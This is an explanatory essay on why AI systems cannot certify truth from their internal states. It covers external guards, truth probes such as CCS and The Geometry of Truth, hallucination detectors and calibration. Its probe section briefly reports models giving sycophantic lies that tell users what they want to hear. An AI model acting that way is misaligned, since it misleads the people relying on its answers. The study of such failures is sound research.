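# Separating representation from reality in AI systems: abstraction firewalls and the limits of model-internal truth

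## What a representation is, and why it cannot establish its own truth

A representation is anything that stands for a state of the world, such as a map, a sentence, a log entry, a predicted image, or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. AI systems act on representations: a chatbot answers using numbers set in training months earlier, and a delivery robot steers by a stored map of the street. Either system can go wrong because the world differs from its representation, which may look the same whether or not it is accurate. One engineering response is an abstraction firewall, a barrier outside the model that holds back the model's output until it passes an independent check. The case for such barriers depends on what any system can establish from its own internal states.

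### Terms

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the difference between a representation and the world state. The world state is how much petrol is in the tank right now, whether or not anything in the car has registered it. The needle's position is a representation of that amount. It is also an observation, meaning a message whose content the world state caused through a sensor, a query or a measurement. In this case, a float rides on the petrol and moves the needle. Observations can be wrong, as when the float sticks, or out of date. The driver, who uses the needle to decide whether to stop, corresponds to an agent in AI, which is a language model or other AI system that takes actions through tools, software or a body.

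Suppose a user asks an office assistant for a room at three. The assistant runs on a language model and can query a room-booking database. The world state is whether Room 4 is free at three. The model's sentence "Room 4 is free" is a representation, and so are the activations (the numbers passing through the network) that produced it. If the assistant queried the database first, the database's reply is an observation. If it did not, it has no observation, but it may still produce exactly the same sentence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the same distinction among an agent's tools. A database query or a sensor reading can serve as an observation, but text that a language model generated cannot. The paper treats the database's answer as the actual state of the world, which slightly overstates the database's reliability, since a colleague may have walked into Room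 4 without booking it.

Researchers who build agents write the same split into their mathematics. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ according to a transition rule $T$, and only then emits an observation $o$ according to a second rule $\Omega$. If the possible states are finite in number, the probability of the next observation is an average over all the states to which the environment might have moved, each weighted by how likely that move was:

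$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \Omega(o \mid s')$$

The language model receives a context, never the state $s$ itself. The context might be a written description of $s$ or a few retrieved files, and it may leave out a fact that the next step depends on.

### Two worlds, one internal state

Certifying a claim means establishing that it is true, not just giving evidence that makes it more probable. There is a short argument that a system cannot certify claims about the world from its internal state alone.

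1. A claim $p$ is true in world $w_1$ and false in world $w_2$.
2. Both worlds leave the system in the same internal state $m$, where $m$ covers everything in it: weights, memory, and every message it has received so far.
3. Any verdict that the system reaches on $p$ from the inside is some function $f(m)$. It makes no difference whether $f$ reads off one activation or runs through an hour of reasoning.
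4. $f(m)$ is the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot be the right answer in both.

The system can decline to answer, but then it gives up the chance to be right as well as the risk of being wrong. Answering at random does not help either. If the system answers "true" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in $w_1$ and $1-q$ in $w_2$. These probabilities sum to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the system is right at most half the time.

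Suppose a developer finishes training a language model in September and doesn't change its weights afterward. In November, the incumbent, Alvarez, runs for re-election against Brandt, and the winner takes office in January. In February, a user asks the model, with no search tool switched on, who holds the office. The weights and the question are the same whichever candidate won, so the model's probability of giving each answer is the same too. Say it names Alvarez 70% of the time and Brandt 30%. Then it is right 70% of the time if Alvarez won and 30% of the time if Brandt did. Letting it reason for longer adds no information about the result, and a bigger model trained on the same text could at most make a better forecast.

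### What the argument leaves open

Internal states can still be useful. If the September text was full of polls with Alvarez far ahead, and candidates with such leads win nine times in ten, then naming the leader, here Alvarez, is correct in nine out of ten such elections. In general, if the probability of $w_1$ given the state $m$ is $\pi$, the best available guess is right with probability $\max(\pi, 1-\pi)$, which can be very close to 1 and is high enough for many decisions.

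The argument also needs two possible worlds that differ on the claim, and for some claims no such pair exists. For example, 17 is prime in every possible world. A system can still get the arithmetic wrong, but that is a computational error, and no new information about the world would fix it. Nor does the argument apply to claims about the internal state itself, such as whether the stored conversation contains the word "president", because worlds with the same internal state cannot differ on them.

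New observations can separate the two worlds. Suppose the user switches on the search tool and it returns a news report of the inauguration, which would have named the other candidate had the vote gone the other way. The system's state after the search then differs between the Alvarez world and the Brandt world, so a function of that state can give the right answer in both. The same thing happens by accident if the user's question mentions "President Brandt". *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) builds on this point by proposing to pair the language model, which chooses actions, with a separate component that estimates the current state of the environment, partly so that the agent can work out whether it needs more information before it acts.

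Even after the search, the system would be in the same state whether the news report was accurate, the page was a hoax, or the new president had resigned this morning. Each observation rules out some possibilities and leaves others. How good the evidence is depends on how many possibilities it rules out and how likely the remaining ones are.

### Meaning, falsity and certification

People often run this argument together with two others, one about meaning and one about error.

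The argument about meaning is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word is defined by more words, so the learner never reaches the things the words refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend the puzzle to language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols but seem to have the same problem. They distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding" and argue that the one that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

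They are hopeful that a language model's internal states can be about the world. On the theories they draw on, an internal state is about something when it carries information about that thing through a causal connection and when evolution or learning selected it for doing so. Text carries such information indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote it. They argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. They imagine a model trained on a lifetime of recorded sights, sounds and movements from millions of people, which would still have only recordings, much as a language model has only text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion, that language models may have a derivative kind of reference inherited from human usage, much as people can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Sceptics such as Emily Bender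 and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained on linguistic form alone lacks the link to what speakers intend to communicate.

The dispute is unresolved, but certification does not depend on its outcome. The sentence "Alvarez holds the office" can refer to Alvarez and to the office and still be false.

The second claim is that a representation can be false, which is almost part of the definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate it with neurons in the visual cortex that natural selection shaped to detect edges. When such a neuron fires with no edge in view, it misrepresents, and it can do so only because its function is to detect edges. A string that is about nothing therefore cannot be wrong about anything. The writer Alfred Korzybski put the point in everyday terms in 1931, when he remarked that a map is not the territory and added that a correct map is useful because its structure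 resembles the territory's. If a map shows a bridge as open and the council then closes the bridge, the map becomes false but looks the same as before.

The third claim, that a representation cannot certify itself, does not follow from fallibility alone, because some errors can be detected from the representation itself. For example, the last digit of a bank card number is calculated from the others, so a computer can detect a single mistyped digit by redoing the calculation, without consulting the bank. But the computer cannot tell from the digits whether a well-formed number belongs to a closed account. The two-worlds argument applies to that error, because the digits are the same whether the account is open or closed.

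Research on the internals of neural networks also has to distinguish these claims. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that internal states get their content from their causal role in a working system, meaning what causes them and what they cause. They test these roles by intervention. A network implements an algorithm if researchers can map the network's parts onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts for the matching variable. In their worked example, a network of thirteen variables implements a small circuit that compares two pairs of binary inputs. A researcher might use this method to show that an activation pattern in the frozen model has the role of "current office-holder" because swapping it changes the answer from Alvarez to Brandt. That would be a discovery about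 the model, but it would not establish who holds the office, since the experiment would give the same result whoever had won.

### What would justify an answer

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a believer must be able to inspect what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker, usually her mental life or what she can reach by reflection. It follows that two thinkers who are internal duplicates have justification for the same beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, one of the best-known arguments for internalism starts from a person whom a demon systematically deceives. Her experiences match those of someone in the ordinary world, and internalists find it intuitive that her beliefs are just as justified, even though they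 are false. The two-worlds argument therefore does not refute internalism, because internalists do not claim that justification guarantees truth. In the election case, an internalist would say that the two copies of the model are equally justified, whoever won.

An internalist standard requires an AI system's answer to come with the sources, dates and steps that support it, in a form that the system or its user can examine. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends such a standard, which it calls reflective knowledge, and treats it as a duty on people, who should apply the highest rational standards in their professional roles. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects to judging language models this way. It argues that human knowledge has always depended on testimony, instruments, archives and communities that correct mistakes, so it makes more sense to ask what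 function a model can perform within such a practice. In the experiments of *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), language models became accurate and confident when researchers supplied true, relevant evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, though it should not change a rational reasoner's probabilities. Newer models may do better, but the reasons a system displays are of limited use if its answers do not follow them.

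On the reliabilist theory that Alvin Goldman published in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces part of the idea to David Armstrong's comparison with a thermometer, which reliably indicates the temperature but cannot show that its readings are correct. The standard objection is Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but most people feel that he is not justified in believing it. A language model whose accuracy nobody has measured is at best in Norman's position. Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by whether its source is on a mental list of processes with good track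 records, which for AI would be test results.

A track record's accuracy figure depends on how one describes the process being assessed, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose we ask the frozen model about 1,000 offices. Since September, 100 of them have held elections, and only 40 of the 1,000 have changed hands, all through those elections. If the model always names the September holder, it is right for 96% of all the offices, 60% of those that held elections, and none of those with a new holder. All three figures are correct. The first will also fall over time, because more elections happen every month and the model's weights don't change.

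The system also cannot establish its own track record by checking its answers against what it already believes. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. When it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such "successes" she decides that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. Some philosophers say the fault is that this is a no-lose investigation, one that could not have counted against the hypothesis whether or not it was true. A model that grades its February answers from its September memory makes the same mistake.

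Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, thinks that internalists and externalists have both compromised so much that pluralism is now a serious option, and for engineering purposes pluralism looks right. A person can use inspectable reasons to find out why a particular answer is wrong, and a measured error rate to decide how far to rely on the next thousand answers. Neither makes the model's internal state a guarantee of truth, and both require evidence from outside the model. She has to check the reasons against the sources and get the error rate from test results.

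### Abstraction firewalls

A barrier at that point has no settled name. *Platform-Independent Firewall Policy Representation* (2008) uses "abstract firewall model" for a generic description of the rules by which network equipment admits or blocks traffic, which has nothing to do with truth. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) comes closer with its Data Abstraction Firewall, which protects privacy by limiting the information an assistant receives. In the broad sense, an abstraction firewall is any barrier, enforced outside the model, at which the model's output counts only as a proposal until it passes a check the model does not control. This sense is more useful for comparing systems that have little in common beyond that structure. The component that accepts or blocks the proposal is called a guard.

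A newspaper could put a guard around the frozen model. When the model drafts a sentence naming Alvarez as president, the publishing software blocks it until a query to the official register, made that day, returns the same name. If the names match, the sentence gains a warrant, which is a chain of observations and accepted rules of inference that supports it. The model's output alone did not provide one. The guard also works from a representation, the register, which can be wrong. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model and the register err independently. If the model errs on 4% of names and the register on 1%, and those errors are independent, a wrong name gets through at most 4 times in 10,000. If the clerk who keeps the register fills it in from the same model's answers, the guard will approve every mistake.

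## Truth probes: looking for true and false inside a language model

For most of a model's sentences, a newspaper has no official register to check against, and finding other evidence takes time. Reading the answer from the model itself would be much faster, if its activations differ between true and false sentences. Researchers look for such a difference with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. On some test sets, probes separate true from false statements almost perfectly. Showing that they detect truth is harder, because many other properties correlate with truth in the examples.

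### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token at each of its layers. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Japan" (false). She runs each one through the model and saves a vector $h$ from one layer. She usually takes it from the last token because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, information from the whole statement has reached that position. She then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

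$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The language model's own weights stay as they were. Because $w$ picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, researchers often speak of a "truth direction".

The researcher tests the probe on labelled statements held out of training. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A harder test uses statements that differ in subject or grammatical structure from the training statements.

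According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the technique to true and false statements in 2023. Both studies used labelled examples.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn something from a model that people don't already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

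1. Turn each yes–no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and save a vector for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Fit a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability $p^+$ and the "No" text a probability $p^-$, choosing the weights that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

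$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The loss for this question is the sum of the two terms, 0.05. To answer the question, the researcher averages 0.9 and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which gives a probability of 0.85 that cats are mammals.

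The method needs both terms. With the consistency term alone, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to every text. The confidence term raises that probe's loss to 0.25 per question. A probe that gave 0 to every text would also have zero loss if the confidence term were used alone.

But the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If the probe gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would again be 0.05, but the answer would be that cats are not mammals. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, be used to identify the "true" end without labels.

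The CCS experiments covered six language models and ten sets of questions. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of those sets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

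In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put some wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because the models behaved much the same when the prompt began with correctly answered questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model's activations still held the truth while its output went wrong.

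### Why an irrelevant feature can reach zero loss

CCS assumes that few features other than truth have the required consistency. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of a question has this consistency. Let $h(q)$ be the value, 0 or 1, of any such feature for a question $q$, and let the probe give $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

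For example, suppose somebody adds the word "Shed" to half of the questions and "Banana" to the rest, and the probe answers "Yes" whenever it finds "Shed":

| Question | Correct answer | Added word | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 7 larger than 9? | No | Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
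| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, which is what a coin would get on average. A perfect truth probe would also have zero loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it. A second theorem starts from any CCS probe and constructs one that gives whatever answers one likes, with exactly the same loss. (It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

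These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe could compute them from a real model's activations. So Farquhar and colleagues ran the banana-and-shed experiment on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them could instead identify the added word every time.

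The added word "Banana" was artificial, but real text is full of opinions, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her verdict, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's verdict and ignored the review. They may only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer. In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about new companies.

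Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different groups believe, and each group's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. The probes they trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. The results therefore count strongly against finding truth by consistency alone, but much less against probes in general.

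### Negation and The Geometry of Truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained with labels, on negated versions of the training statements. The probes failed to generalise even to those. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features with no correlation to truth.

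Negation could mislead a probe trained only on affirmative statements. Such a probe can do well by detecting whether two names belong together. It would then correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would also give "Paris is not in France" a high score because the names are the same.

Marks and Tegmark designed the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) partly to deal with this objection. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negations and combinations using "and" and "or". They also made a dataset of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, to check whether a probe was only separating probable text from improbable text. The negations also help to separate truth from probability. The correlation between truth and the probability that the model assigned to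 the text was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, since a model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

They then tested whether a probe for one subject worked on another. In the two larger models they studied, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. The wording of the statements cannot explain this accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that uses only the statements' words. On the same transfer, the probes score 0.97 and the classifier scores 0.49.

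That result depends on training with both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. If the training set has only "larger than" and the test set only "smaller than", the words-only classifier gets everything wrong, as expected if it has learned that a big number at the start means "true". The probe scores 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model, which is almost exactly backwards, and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Training on statements together with their opposites is a practical remedy, but the researcher has to think of the relevant opposites beforehand.

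Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds. They gave the model a prompt with two Spanish statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third with no label, and measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Then they added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured again. The score, called the normalised indirect effect, is 0 if the addition changes nothing and 1 if the model now treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. For example, if the difference in probability averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the addition raises false statements to 0.5, the score is

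$$\frac{0.5 - (-0.6)}{0.8 - (-0.6)} = \frac{1.1}{1.4} \approx 0.79$$

The outcome depended on how the direction was found. One simple method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, this method gave 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and subtracting the direction from true statements gave 0.97. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, gave only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified statements about equally well. A probe can therefore be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's output.

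However, a direction from the likely-or-unlikely text also scored 0.70 for turning false into true, even though its probe classified statements poorly. The 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish test statements may explain this score. The statements were also all uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from a property like "commonly believed".

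### True, false and neither

A probe with only two answers has to label every statement true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that most probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that two answers are enough. The second is that labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned. For example, an atlas shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but the name Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. The third is that the last token carries the whole signal.

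Their alternative sorts statements into true, false and neither. A statement is "neither" when the model's training gives too little support for it and too little for its negation. They took statements about cities, medicines and word meanings from reference databases. For the "neither" class, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model could have learned anything about these names.

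Their method, sAwMIL, searches every token in the statement for the few that carry a signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can make the statement true or false. sAwMIL fits separate classifiers for true, false and neither, and combines them. It also reports a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new statements resemble those used to set up the method. If the set contains both "true" and "neither", the probe could not rule out either one.

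Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two-answer probes, including Marks and Tegmark's, often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly to new subjects. sAwMIL did better on both counts. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which suggests that a low score for truth differs from a high score for falsehood.

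The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the two-answer probes were trained without any "neither" examples. They could return "neither" only when an added procedure failed to select exactly one of true and false. Invented words may also be unusual to a model in ways that real but unfamiliar names aren't, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their stand-ins for missing knowledge need further validation. "Neither" describes the model's knowledge, so a statement about the location of a village that never appeared in the training text can be "neither" for the model and still be true.

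### Rewording and new subjects

If activations represent the truth of a statement, rewording it without changing its meaning should make little difference to a probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reversed clauses in the style of Yoda. They also negated statements and swapped the labels. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of at least 0.96. In every model family tested, the AUC fell as the altered text became less probable under the model.

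They trained new probes on the altered text each time, so the decline does not come only from applying an old probe to new material. True and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves. Separation also declined on questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. Some of the decline may have little to do with truth, since heavy typos can make a sentence hard for anyone to read, but that explanation does not apply to a good translation, which keeps the whole meaning.

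*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register, or style of language, of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact. But negation caused failures, and so did moving to a different collection of questions, even from one set of medical exams to another. A hospital that tested a probe on one exam would therefore have little assurance that it would work on another.

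*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain many truth-related directions, some of which work across most subjects while others work only in one. This could explain why probes transfer well in some cases and badly in others. In the paper's experiments, probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts within a story, but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well, so a general direction did exist. However, its training data included labelled examples of sycophancy, and detecting a new kind of falsehood might require new examples.

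### Detecting hallucinations

For practical use, it may be enough for a probe to detect hallucinations, the plausible but false details that language models produce, even if it can't find truth in general. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect made-up names, dates and citations. To get labels, they had a model with web search look up the details in thousands of long answers.

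On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also fine-tuned small parts of the model reached 0.90. A common alternative, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71 and needed far more computation. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, though they were trained to detect only made-up details. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

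The best argument for probes is that they add almost no delay, whereas checking every claim against outside sources is often too slow when somebody is waiting for an answer. A fact-checker can use even an imperfect score to find the sentences that most need checking.

A probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 100 names and dates in an answer are fabricated and, at the chosen threshold, the probe flags 80% of the fabrications and 20% of the accurate details. It then flags 8 fabrications and 18 accurate details, so most of its warnings are wrong. These warnings may be good enough for deciding what a fact-checker should check first, but they would be a poor basis for deleting sentences automatically.

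Being able to detect an error also doesn't mean being able to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations from activations, but pushing the activations along the detected direction did not reduce the hallucinations. Pushing activations worked for Marks and Tegmark's short TRUE-or-FALSE prompts, but it may not work when a model writes open-ended text.

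### Do models represent propositions?

A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, and it is what can be true or false. "Snow is white" and its French translation express the same proposition. In *Language Without Propositions*, a philosophy preprint, Mácha (2026) argues that language models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions. On his account, they represent meaning at the level of tokens, so truth and falsity cannot constrain what they write. He calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that neither the training text nor the user's prompt reliably indicates which claims are true. A model could have either problem without the other.

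The probe results count against the strong version of his thesis. Marks and Tegmark found information about the whole statement in the activations at its final punctuation mark, and changing that information changed whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE. This is hard to explain if the model represents meaning only token by token. Obeso and colleagues' probes could often pick out made-up details, so the activations differ between accurate and fabricated claims as the model writes them.

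Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible account of how such a representation could arise in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two kinds of text apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false. They found a similar pattern in larger, pretrained models.

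But other results support a weaker version of the thesis. If a model represented propositions in the full sense, it would represent a sentence and its translation as having the same truth value, and adding "not" would reverse that value. Haller and colleagues found that the separation between true and false statements weakens when the wording changes. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, true and false statements about cities lie in one order when affirmative and the opposite order when negated. The orders match only in later layers. Mácha also objects that training after the initial stage can disturb any propositional content in a model's middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives this some support, reporting that such training moves sycophantic lies further from other kinds of falsehood.

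On this evidence, larger models represent something like the truth of simple sentences, but not reliably enough for these representations to count as the stable propositions Mácha has in mind. Even if they did, his truth source problem would remain because, as he points out, the ability to represent true propositions is no use to a model that has received none.

### What a probe may be tracking

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a truthfulness probe as telling whether the model believes a statement. The probe's score could also follow the truth, what the training text asserted, or what the people who made the labels believed. For a sentence like "Paris is in France", these all agree. They come apart in other cases:

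| Statement | In the world | In the training text | In the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alvarez holds the office", after Brandt has won and taken over | False | True | True if the labels date from September, false if from February |
| "Humans use 10% of their brains" | False | Often asserted | False if the labeller knows it is a myth |
| The correct name of a witness in an obscure court case | True | Absent | "Not supported" if a web search finds nothing |

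Mácha uses the brain myth as an example and cites a study of large text collections, where the myth appears much more often than the correction. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation suggests that a probe could classify a shared error as true if otherwise accurate texts repeat it.

Obeso and colleagues' labels depend partly on the labelling procedure, which counted a detail as hallucinated when the search returned too little information to decide. A human checker agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 729 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce these mistakes.

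*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on examples where the prompt prescribes an answer and the model complies. In its setup, the prescribed answer determines the true one exactly, so a probe can learn either and pass the usual tests. More test statements of the same kind won't show which one it learned. Finding out requires examples where the prescribed answer doesn't determine the true one, and someone has to know the true answer to construct them.

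Every accuracy figure for a probe depends on labels from outside the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their labels from databases, and Obeso and colleagues used web search. Even Burns and colleagues, who trained without labels, needed reference answers to measure how often CCS was right. Farquhar and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy will be hardest for future systems that contain information people lack, since nobody will have the labels.

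The frozen election model's activations are the same whichever candidate won, so somebody has to look up the result to know whether a probe's score for "Alvarez holds the office" is right.

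## Confidence: what a model can report about its own errors

A user who can't read a model's activations can still ask the model how sure it is. She might accept its answer that Alvarez holds the office if it reports 95% confidence, but look it up if it reports 55%. This is sensible only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Even then, the percentage describes a group of similar answers, so hers could still be wrong.

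### Calibration

A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The statistician Philip Dawid described this standard for weather forecasters in 1982. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 90 are correct, and 60% to the other 100, of which 60 are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which ten of the 90% answers are wrong, because all 100 have the same confidence.

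Another model gives 75% confidence to every answer and gets 150 of the 200 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The AUC, applied to correct and wrong answers instead of true and false statements, measures this difference. With ties counting as half, it is 0.70 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. A model can also have a high AUC and poor calibration, for example if it gives 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one.

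Calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the frozen election model gives 96% confidence every time, it is calibrated on all 1,000 offices but badly overconfident about the 100 that held elections, where a user is most likely to need help.

### Why training on text produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. It starts with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and compares generating text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

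Any base model can do the judging task. Let $E$ be the set of plausible but false texts and $V$ the set of valid ones. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of texts in $E$. The test is an equal mixture of valid texts from the training distribution and random errors. If the model misjudges a fraction $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

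$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Accepting a false text means giving it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model will sometimes generate it. Rejecting valid texts leads to errors less directly. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts below this threshold as the training distribution does. If few of those texts are valid, most of that probability falls on false ones. $\delta$ measures the difference between the two totals. Training to predict text pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the predictions.

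A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the version of the theorem for questions is $2/364$, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20% of the test texts and $\delta$ is 0.02, it generates errors at least $0.40 - 0.005 - 0.02 \approx 37\%$ of the time.

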